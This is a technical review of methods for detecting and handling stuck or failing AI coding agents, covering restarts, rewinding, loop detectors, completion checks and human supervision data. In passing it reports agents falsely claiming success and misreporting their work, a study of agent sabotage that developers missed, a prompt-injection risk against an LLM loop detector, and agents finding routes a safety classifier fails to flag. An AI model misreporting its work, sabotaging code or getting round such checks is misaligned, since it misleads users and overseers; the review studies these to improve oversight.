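Sending advice is cheap and leaves the agent's work in place, but whether it helps depends on which agent receives it. In SWE-PRM, a stronger model reviews a coding agent's steps during the run and sends it feedback based on a list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues reproduced the method for *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and 500 runs per agent:

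| Agent's model | Solved without advice | Solved with advice | Recovered / disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 63 / 42 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 40 / 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 24 / 40 |

The advice seems to have helped the weakest agent and hurt the strongest. Neither change is quite statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.050 and 0.060), but the difference between them is harder to attribute to chance. The recovery condition would predict some of this pattern, since the strongest agent had more successes to disrupt. It doesn't explain all of it, because the advice also recovered a smaller share of the strongest agent's failures (14%) than of the weakest agent's (24%).

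More detailed advice does not reliably improve results. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. On HotPotQA, this lowered MiniMax's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7% and raised Qwen's from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% Qwen reached with no critic.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live test, which comes from Meta. The system checks coding agents at regular intervals for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. When it finds one of these problems, it inserts advice that the developer does not see. A language model judged that 90.9% of agents recovered after a single piece of advice.

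That figure has no comparison group, and many of the agents would presumably have recovered without advice, as Duan and colleagues' recordings suggest. The figure also covers only conversations in which the system intervened once. An agent that kept misbehaving would usually have triggered a second intervention and been excluded. In conversations with several interventions, the rate was 79.1%.

The controlled results are more modest. In one experiment, the detector ran on all the selected traffic, but only some of the agents received advice. The detector found misbehaviour in 15.1% of checks with advice and 18.6% without. In a separate 15-day trial, the system was switched on for half of the live traffic. Tokens per session fell by 5.3% and developers' interventions per session by 4.2%. Nanda and colleagues do not report whether the agents completed more tasks, so the savings could partly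 come from agents that gave up sooner. Among the agents that did not recover, 22% had ended the task prematurely.

### Returning to an earlier state

Undoing removes a mistaken action from the agent's workspace, while a warning leaves it there. On HotPotQA, undoing did less damage than warnings for all three models. But undoing only the last action can't fix a mistake made twenty steps earlier.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how far back to go. The harness saves a checkpoint of the agent's history and files before every model call. When the agent decides it can't make further progress, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which explanations it has ruled out. The harness then restores the history and files to that point and adds the note.

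The test used 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it was told the first requirement that the work didn't meet. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed the same requirement. By continuing, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts did better than continuing for both models, and rewinding did best.

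The agents had no limit on steps or tokens, which favours methods that retry. They also received reliable feedback after every submission, so they could judge whether they were stuck from that feedback and not only from their own confidence. An agent without such feedback might rewind and discard a correct solution, much as Qwen abandoned correct answers on HotPotQA.

Rewinding, like any return to a checkpoint, can't undo an email the agent has already sent. A restart can be worse, because a new run with no record of the first may send the email again.

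### Restarting with the earlier edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* most clearly compares two responses to the same alarms. Its monitor is trained partly on test progress. To label a moment in a recorded run, Wang and colleagues repeated the commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the project, extracted the patch and ran the tests that a correct fix has to turn from failing to passing. The monitor learns to estimate the share of these tests that pass, so it doesn't need the hidden tests during a live run.

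With a false-stop budget of 5%, this extra training raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% in one comparison, but it made little difference at looser budgets.

An alarm requires several high scores, in total or in a row. Wang and colleagues chose the settings that caught the most failing runs without exceeding a set limit on false stops. With a 5% limit, stopping runs without restarting them saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. For restarts, they raised the limit to 10% or 25%, since a false stop matters less if the next run can still succeed.

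The new run starts with the original code and none of the old conversation. It can use a command to view, apply or revert the old run's edits, but is instructed to reproduce the bug before trying them. This is meant to keep useful work without passing on the old run's mistaken reasoning.

The table compares these restarts with the cold restarts described earlier, both with a false-stop budget of 25%. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages, and the last column applies Vasudev and colleagues' condition to all 500 runs.

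| Response to the same alarms | Failing runs recovered | Good runs lost | Tasks solved | Extra tokens | Failure rate needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 18.2% | 32% |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 43.8% | 10% |

Without interruptions, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks and failed 33.4%. That failure rate is barely high enough for cold restarts to help, but far higher than it needs to be for restarts that keep the old edits. Both kinds of restart used the same monitor. Keeping the edits improved results mostly by losing fewer good runs, and otherwise by recovering more failures.

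The method may lose fewer good runs partly because it stops them later. After an alarm, it lets the old run make its next edit and then waits until five steps pass without another edit, so a good run may finish its fix before the harness cuts it off. When Wang and colleagues collected the edits immediately instead, the method lost 18.8% of the good runs rather than 8.8%.

The agent used 43.8% more tokens to solve an additional 5.2% of the tasks, so each additional success took about as many tokens as eight ordinary runs. With a 10% budget, the agent solved 69.8% of tasks and used 30.3% more tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the same tokens for ordinary second attempts, with a check to choose between patches, would have solved more.

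The method also raised the success rates of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B by 3 to 4 points. Its advantage over cold restarts was not statistically significant for either model alone. Each restart had a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' replays used a shared limit, under which continuing beat cold restarts.

### Handing the task to a stronger model

If an agent fails because its model is too weak, another attempt by the same model is unlikely to help. *Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) gives the unfinished work to a stronger model instead. The system runs 5 or 10 attempts at a task in parallel and combines their tool calls into a graph. A neural network uses the graph to predict whether the attempts will collectively succeed. If the network predicts failure at the halfway point, the stronger model takes over the unfinished attempts, along with their history.

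They tested three software agents, two that locate bugs and one that repairs them. The weaker models were Llama-3-8B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, and the stronger ones were GPT-4o and GPT-4. All of these models are now old. With AutoFL, one of the bug-locating agents, the system found 74% as many bugs as the stronger model alone, at 24% of the cost.

The other two agents did less well. The last column below shows the estimated result if the operator had spent the same money without a monitor, by giving a random share of the tasks to the stronger model from the start.

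| Agent | Weaker model only | Handover halfway | Stronger model only | Random share to the stronger model, at the handover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL | 120 bugs, $3 | 171 bugs, $69 | 230 bugs, $289 | About 146 bugs |
| AutoCodeRover | 111 bugs, $130 | 160 bugs, $442 | 206 bugs, $531 | About 185 bugs |
| RepairAgent | 117 bugs, $323 | 146 bugs, $1,617 | 185 bugs, $2,498 (estimated) | About 157 bugs |

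For AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent, random assignment would have been more cost-effective. GPT-4 often finished AutoCodeRover's tasks within a few steps, so the weaker model's half of the work replaced little of what GPT-4 would have done. The inherited history may also have held the stronger model back, but Kim and Yoo did not compare this with a fresh start at the same point.

The abstract also reports that handovers turned up to 27.57% of failing attempts into successes. That figure comes from a simulation in which the stronger model makes its own complete attempts after the weaker model has made one full attempt. The percentage is a share of all tasks, including those that would have succeeded anyway.

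Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested a simpler trigger on household simulations and text games, with a limit of 40 steps. In one version, they asked the agent's own model after every step whether to stop because the agent was looping, had finished or could no longer succeed. In another, the agent's instructions told it to exit in those cases.

The results depended heavily on the model and the task. On ALFWorld, asking after every step reduced Mistral-24B's average run from 25.9 to 20.5 steps, while its success rate fell only from 58.2% to 57.5%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the same check reduced its average run from 36.9 to 9.5 steps and its success rate from 15.6% to 3.3%. The model took more steps per success there than it had without the check.

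Lu and colleagues also measured progress lost through early exits, but they counted only the tasks where progress fell. Llama-70B therefore had an average loss of 5.8 points on ALFWorld in a setting where its overall progress had increased. Chance differences between runs would produce a loss on this measure even if exiting early had no effect.

They then let Llama-70B take over when Mistral-24B stopped early, within the same 40 steps. They report that success rose by more than 10%, but their task-by-task results show seven tasks gained and two lost out of 134, a net gain of about four percentage points. Llama-70B solved 76.1% of these tasks when it worked alone from the start, so starting with the smaller model makes sense only if the larger model's steps cost sufficiently more.

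### What to measure in a pilot

Recovery and disruption rates vary with the agent, the tasks and the intervention, so a team that wants to use such a trigger has to test it with its own. The team should count recoveries and disruptions separately. If it can copy the agent's complete state, it can branch runs as Xiao and colleagues did, repeating each branch several times if the model's output is random.

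When agents act on live systems, their runs cannot be branched, but the team can randomly decide at each alarm whether to intervene or leave the run alone. The runs left alone show how many would have recovered without intervention, and their outcomes can be used to recalibrate the monitor, as in Hansen and Cohen's remedy. If an agent could do serious damage, the team should randomise only among safe responses.

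Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not a small gain. If ten outcomes change, a split of eight recoveries to two disruptions is still compatible with chance (*p* = 0.11). To have the usual 80% chance of a significant result, the coin-flip design would need a little over 200 alarms in each group if the benefit were as large as the one Wang and colleagues found. Their monitor stopped 39% of runs, so producing that many alarms would take about 1,100 runs.

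The comparison should include rules that need no monitor, such as intervening at random moments, imposing a step limit, or using a stronger model on a random share of tasks. The team should also record when each intervention happens, because delaying it by a few steps may prevent most disruptions or remove the benefit.

An experiment should count the resources used by the monitor, the interrupted run and any replacement, as well as the time people spend on false alarms. It should count emails, payments and other outside effects separately, because a restart can repeat them even if the new run passes its test.

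## When people interrupt agents in everyday use

In everyday use, the person who set the task usually decides when to intervene, whereas software decided in the experiments above. That person may be watching the agent, doing something else or supervising several agents at once. Usage records from coding agents show how often people step in and roughly why, but they provide much less evidence about whether people picked the right moment.

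### How long Claude Code works between stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest collection of usage data, covering millions of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code and with agents that customers run on Anthropic's models. Its timing figures come from Claude Code, because Anthropic could follow whole sessions only there. In this study, a *turn* starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. A turn can contain many steps, and a task can take several turns.

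The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users brought shorter tasks. Most turns therefore end before an interruption could save much, and the long runs where a trigger would matter most are a tiny share of the data.

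At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The differences could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, or because people who stay for 750 sessions worked differently from the start.

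The approval rates reflect a default that no longer applies to most individual users. Since 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans have sent actions to an automatic check instead of to the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Why people and agents stop

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, the category closest to being stuck. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. So at least about a fifth of interruptions had little to do with a failing agent. A monitor trained to treat every interruption as a sign of failure would learn from many misleading examples.

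When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though the questions may not have come at useful moments.

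Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found the opposite in logs that open-source developers had agreed to publish:

| Claude Code sessions | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
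| Turns that users interrupted | About 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 3.5–5.2% |
| Questions from Claude | More frequent than interruptions | 3.0–3.2% of turns |

The developers in the second study were early adopters who chose to share their work, and the two studies may define questions differently. Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected, rejected or complained about the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. When a typical turn takes 20 seconds, users lose little time by waiting for it to end.

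Users' experience with the subject also matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which typically had around four turns. Each prompt led to about five actions in novices' sessions and twelve in experts'. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices may give up on work that a better instruction could rescue. But Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts used to judge success, so a session that went badly could have made its user look inexperienced.

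### Whether an interruption was right

These figures don't show how an interrupted turn would have ended without the interruption. From August to December 2025, the success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so they don't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

Interruptions also make it harder to tell which runs failed. When Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common patterns was a user ending the session before the agent had produced anything meaningful. It isn't clear from a low rating alone whether the user cut off good work or stopped a hopeless run.

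In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's behavior. These came from 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.5% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. Duan and colleagues' finding that agents resolved about half of their own errors is not directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer complained about, which leaves out mistakes that the agent fixed first.

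The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction. In 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. A progress measure would catch few of the instruction violations, since an agent can pass more tests while breaking a rule about which files to change.

### Predicting when a user will step in

If an agent could predict when its user wanted to step in, it could pause only then. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each using an agent for 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget. Some hardly ever intervened. Others took over late and kept control, alternated with the agent throughout, or stepped in briefly and handed the task back.

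Huq and colleagues trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The best trained model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The reported accuracy gains of 61 to 63 percentage points are large because the models were right on only 18% to 24% of steps before training. The best model's other scores imply that it predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. It therefore missed most interventions, but half of its alarms were right, compared with about 15% if it had raised them at random.

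In a live test by Huq and colleagues, the agent asked for input only when a model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% better on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Only four of the original participants returned, and the other twelve people had never used the earlier version.

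A model trained on people's interruptions learns from both well-timed and badly timed ones, so even a perfect prediction of what users will do would not identify when they should intervene.

### Showing people how the agent is doing

People watching an agent often struggle to judge how its run is going. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's actions hard to follow. One said a task might take "five seconds, or like an hour", and often missed when the agent finished.

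Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that answers questions about the run and points out decisions the agent has made, without affecting the agent's work. In a test, the 16 participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher mental workload. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), one participant similarly valued being able to ask about the agent's current state without stopping it.

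In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard that shows which agents are running, waiting for an answer or finished. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on one project with the dashboard and 20 minutes on another without it. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without it. They did not rate their control over the agents or their success in redirecting them significantly higher.

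The system also included a planning tool that divided the work between agents, so the gain can't be attributed to the dashboard alone. The developers didn't have to review or merge code, which would have taken up some of the time saved. None of the three studies shows whether a better view of progress leads people to interrupt at better moments.

### False alarms reduce attention

A trigger that alerts a person works only if the person responds. If a monitor flags half of the failing runs and its user acts on half of those alarms, the user interrupts only a quarter of the failing runs.

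Permission requests are a large-scale example, because a request to approve a harmless command is in effect a false alarm. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands while working on code, and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous request. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

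Declining attention could explain this pattern, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who read least carefully. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would matter less to them than in their own projects. Anthropic used the results to argue for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex.

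Research on other alarm systems describes a *cry-wolf effect*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises evidence that frequent false alarms reduce trust, slow people's responses and make them less likely to respond at all. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several driving-simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In its own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings.

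The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes among clinicians: too much information to process, and habituation to repeated alerts. An operator could reduce overload by sending fewer alarms of every kind, but to reduce habituation it would matter more to stop repeating the same alarm about the same run.

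Even an accurate warning may not lead people to intervene. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor showed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have studied a second limit on supervision. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its simplest form,

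fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) ÷ attention time

Suppose a coding agent can safely work alone for 12 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes. One person can then supervise (12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5 agents. The person checks the first agent from minute 0 to minute 3, the second from minute 3 to minute 6, and so on. The fifth check ends at minute 15, when the first agent has been alone for 12 minutes. With a sixth agent, each would be alone for 15 minutes, 3 minutes longer than is safe.

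If the person in the original example needs an extra minute per check to remember what each agent was doing, the limit falls from five agents to (12 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4. One 3-minute false alarm per agent per hour also lowers the limit to four, because it raises the attention each agent needs from 12 minutes per hour to 15.

A reliable progress or failure monitor could raise the limit by letting people leave agents alone for longer. If it doubled the neglect time to 24 minutes, one person could supervise nine agents instead of five. But if the monitor misses failures, the person will leave agents alone for longer than is safe.

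The formula gives an upper limit, because it leaves the person no spare time and assumes that agents never need help at the same time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. In practice, developers run few agents at once. Of the 14 experienced users Long and colleagues interviewed, eight typically ran three sessions, and they often discovered late that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

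The safe neglect time also depends on the reason for checking. Twelve minutes may be acceptable if the only risk is wasted tokens. If an agent could delete a database 30 seconds after a check, the neglect time is 30 seconds and the fan-out is (0.5 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 1.2. One person could supervise only one such agent, unless automated limits block the dangerous action between checks.

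## Stopping rules built into agent software

When nobody is watching an agent, the rules in its harness determine when it stops. Most count something simple, such as steps, dollars or identical actions in a row. A few use a language model to judge whether the task is complete or the agent is stuck. None of the rules described below forecasts the remaining cost or calculates a probability of success, so research on such estimates has had little visible effect on them.

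Vendors revise these rules often, so the values here are those documented in early December 2026 unless another date is given. By then, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code mentioned version 2.1.314.

### Caps and budgets

Like Codex, Anthropic's software kit for building agents runs an agent until its model stops calling tools, unless the developer caps the number of steps or the spending.

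A step cap can make a finished task look like a failure. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes a login bug in its third step and reruns the three tests, which all pass. It then reports the result in a fourth step. With a cap of three, the bug would be fixed, but the run would return an error and no closing message. A script that restarts every run with that error would repeat finished work.

In Claude Code, both caps work only in unattended runs, and there is no step limit by default. The spending cap is approximate because Claude Code checks it against its own estimate of the cost. Spending can exceed the cap, so Anthropic advises leaving headroom. The spending count also restarts when someone resumes the conversation, so a script that sets a $5 cap and resumes the run three times can spend about $20.

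A budget can also be advisory. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature in beta testing for four Claude models, the developer sets a token budget for the whole task, including the model's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The model receives a running countdown, which Anthropic intends to help it finish gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings, whereas a hard cap might cut it off in the middle of an edit.

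The countdown shows how many tokens are left, but the agent still has to judge how much work it can do with them. Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate how many tokens they still need, so an agent with 20,000 left may start a repair that takes 40,000. Because the budget is advisory, an operator who needs a firm limit also has to set a cap.

### How a loop detector works

OpenHands, the open-source harness behind many of the runs in *Continue or Restart?*, has a loop detector that is on by default. It searches the history since the user's last message for five patterns:

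- the same action with the same result, four times
- the same action leading to an error, three times
- three messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress
- two different action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors because the history no longer fits in the model's context window

Two actions match if they have the same tool, the same content and the same *thought*, which is the text the agent writes alongside the action. Two results match if they have the same tool and content. The detector ignores event IDs and timestamps, which differ even when the agent does the same thing twice.

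The table applies the first pattern to three invented logs. In the first two, the login agent is looking for the mobile login code under the wrong name. In the third, the agent is waiting for a slow build it started.

| Step | Exact loop | Reworded loop | Waiting for a build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Find the mobile login code." Searches for `mobile_login`; no matches | "Find the mobile login code." Searches for `mobile_login`; no matches | "Check the build." Requests its status; "running" |
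| 2 | Identical | "The mobile code must be somewhere." Same search; no matches | Identical |
| 3 | Identical | "Let me look for it once more." Same search; no matches | Identical |
| 4 | Identical | "I need to locate the mobile login." Same search; no matches | Identical |
| Verdict | Stuck | Not stuck | Stuck |

The detector catches the exact loop at step 4. It misses the second loop, which is just as wasteful, because the thoughts differ. A detector that ignored thoughts would catch the second loop, but it could still miss an agent that searched for `mobileLogin` and then `login_mobile`. Trying a few such variations is a sensible way to search, so comparing text isn't enough to tell whether the agent is stuck.

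The third verdict is a false alarm, since the build might have finished a minute later. If the status had changed from "running, 40%" to "running, 45%", the detector would not have reacted, because the results would have differed. But any change in the output keeps the detector from reacting, even one unrelated to progress. A test program that prints how long it took will usually print a slightly different number each time, which can hide a real loop.

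Some loops also match none of the five patterns. For example, an agent can cycle through three different actions without taking the same action twice in a row or alternating between two. Because the search begins at the user's last message, a user who types "keep going" makes it skip everything earlier.

### Where other detectors draw the line

Three other systems use different definitions of repetition: OpenClaw, an open-source agent; the "doom loop" detector in the software kit from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models; and *LoopDetector*, part of AG2's framework for building agents.

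| Detector | What counts as repetition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The same tool with the same inputs; blocking also requires identical results | Warning at 10 repeats, block at 20, general cut-off at 30 |
| OpenRouter | The same tool with the same inputs, even if the agent uses other tools in between | The developer sets a threshold for each response |
| AG2 | The same tool with the same inputs, three times in a row | Warning only |

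OpenRouter's rule can catch a loop that rotates through three tools, which the patterns in OpenHands would miss. However, an agent that reruns the same test command after every edit also builds up a streak under that rule alone, even if each edit fixes another test. OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool that they know repeats harmlessly. Several identical calls sent at once count as one, because the model has not yet received a result that should have changed its next call.

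AG2's threshold matches the definition of repetition in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. At the rate reported there for one model, about one run in eight would produce a warning. That rate is tolerable if the warning is only logged, but a harness that halted every such run might lose a lot of good work.

OpenClaw handles changing output by ignoring details such as a command's duration and process number when it compares results. It also has a polling detector, which reacts when repeated status checks show no change. The detector delays the false alarm in the build example but doesn't prevent it. If the block comes at 20 repeats and the agent checks once a minute, the build has about 20 minutes to finish.

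OpenClaw turns these detectors off by default. Its developers advise turning them on for smaller models and write that "flagship models rarely need" them. They give no figures, but the advice is consistent with what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found, that signs of failure were clearest in the weakest models.

A narrower guard is on by default. When an agent's history overflows the context window, the harness *compacts* it into a shorter version and the agent tries again. If the agent then makes the same call three times in a row, with the same inputs and byte-for-byte identical results, the guard ends the run. Without this guard, a run could fill its context, compact it and return to the same loop indefinitely.

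Products also differ in what they do after detecting a loop. OpenRouter can block the repeated call, stop the run, or hand the next step to a stronger model before returning to the cheaper one. It warns that blocking without a stop rule can leave the model retrying the blocked call forever. Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, first inserts a message telling the model to take a step back and ends the run only if it detects a loop again, according to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which copies this approach.

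The same comment says that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection because their developers trust the model. This is no longer quite true of Claude Code, since its completion check includes a simple test for inactivity.

### Asking a model whether the agent is stuck

Gemini CLI uses simple code to catch identical tool calls, and Google (2025) also describes a check for repeated sentences in the model's output. In longer runs, Gemini CLI also periodically uses a language model to assess from the recent history whether the agent has become unproductive. This is closer to estimating progress than counting repeated actions is, and it can in principle catch loops that vary in wording without mistaking harmless waiting for a loop.

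LLM-based loop detection can also mistake legitimate batch jobs, such as adding a header to many files, for loops. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026), a change the project accepted in March 2026, was meant to reduce these errors. The model had been given only the recent steps and not the user's request, so it couldn't recognize that the repetition was the task. It also wasn't instructed to compare the inputs of each call, so edits to twenty different files looked like one edit repeated twenty times.

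The change gave the model the original request and told it to compare file paths, line numbers and content. It also moved the first check from step 30 to step 40 and raised the default interval between checks from 3 steps to 10. Fewer checks mean fewer chances of a false alarm, but an agent that starts rewording the same failed search at step 10 can now continue for 30 steps before the first check.

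An automated reviewer pointed out that text in the user's request could now act as an instruction to the detector, for example by telling it never to report a loop. SandyTao520 responded by putting the request inside tags, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The description of the change lists 51 software tests but does not report how many good runs the detector had been stopping or how many real loops the later checks would miss.

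### Checks before an agent may finish

Loop detectors stop agents that run too long, while *completion checks* keep an agent working when it tries to finish too early. These checks matter because agents often report success in failed runs.

In Claude Code, a user can set a goal, such as "all tests in the login folder pass". Whenever Claude would normally hand control back to the user, a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude keeps working, with the model's reason as guidance. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" ends the goal, and "impossible" is recorded as a failure.

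Anthropic presents this as a way to have a fresh model decide instead of the one doing the work. The fresh model can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has put into the conversation. Advani's judges, which also relied on transcripts, often missed false claims of success. Anthropic recommends goals that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that reports no errors. Even with such a goal, the verdict will be "met" while the bug remains if the login folder has no test for the mobile app.

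The "impossible" verdict comes closest of these rules to forecasting failure. It resembles the answer Lin and colleagues asked agents for, except that a separate model gives it. A wrong verdict does limited damage because the files stay as they are and the user can set the goal again, but in an overnight run the agent would sit idle until morning.

Anthropic suggests limiting the length of a run by adding a clause to the goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns". This limit depends on a model's judgment, because Claude reports its progress and the evaluator decides from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Claude Code enforces one limit by itself. If Claude keeps replying to the evaluator for several rounds without using any tools, Claude Code stops the loop, warns the user and keeps the goal for later.

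Users who want a stricter check can write a *Stop hook*, a script that runs whenever Claude tries to finish. The script can run the tests itself and make Claude continue if one fails, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's closing message or another model's reading of it.

A faulty or impossible check could keep the agent working forever, so Anthropic's software ends the exchange after the hook has sent Claude back eight times in a row. But the count returns to zero whenever Claude uses a tool, so the limit only stops an agent that responds to the check without using any tools. The login agent would keep going, because it resets the count by editing the form after every rejection and then fails the mobile test again. In an unattended run, a step or spending cap would eventually end this loop, if the operator had set one.

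In Claude Code, Claude can start a slow build in the background and end its turn, which is better than polling repeatedly. The harness delivers the result when the build finishes. While a goal is active, Claude Code postpones the completion check until no background work is running.

If the work takes longer than 30 minutes, the harness has Claude read the work's output and decide whether to keep waiting, fix it or stop it. The next check-in comes an hour later, and further ones follow every two hours. The growing interval suits a build that is merely slow, but a build that hangs just after a check-in can waste up to two hours. If nothing else is happening in the session, the check-ins pause after the third, about three and a half hours in, until the user sends another message.

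### Escalation after repeated refusals

The rules described so far mainly limit waste, while Claude Code's automatic approval check is meant to prevent harm. A second model, the *classifier*, reviews risky actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. By default, these include production deployments and mass deletions of cloud storage. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach.

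Claude Code stops relying on its classifier and asks the user about each action once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Automatic approval resumes when the user approves the action they were asked about. Users can't change either limit.

Three blocks in a row suggest a specific problem. According to Anthropic, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A person can supply that information quickly. The count toward the twenty-block limit resets only after the limit is reached, so a long, healthy session can reach it through occasional classifier errors alone. If the classifier wrongly blocked one command in a hundred, the session would reach the limit after about 2,000 reviewed commands. Blocks seem to be uncommon in practice. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto,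 included any.

This escalation only works if someone is available to respond. In an unattended run with no way to ask for approval, reaching a threshold changes very little. The action stays blocked, but the harness lets Claude keep working. Blocking the action may prevent the specific harm the classifier detected, but it doesn't reduce waste, and letting the run continue gives the agent more chances to find a route that the classifier fails to flag as dangerous.

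Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has refused any action that would normally need a person's approval if the run is unattended and started without a chosen permission mode. The operator can avoid this by approving actions in advance or providing another way to approve them. Otherwise, the agent may spend the night trying commands that will be refused.

Users can also set conditions in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployment, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. This guards against Claude acting on a false claim of completion when doing so would cause damage. However, the protection can disappear in a long run, because the classifier rereads the condition from the conversation at each check, and compaction may remove that message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any condition that must hold.

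### Resuming and rewinding

Stopping an agent usually doesn't erase its work. Claude Code saves conversations to disk by default, and a user can resume one or branch off a copy. Edits already made to files stay in place. But a run that reaches its step cap ends without a final message, so the user has to work out from the history how far the agent got.

Before each message from the user, Claude Code also saves a checkpoint of the files it has edited. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

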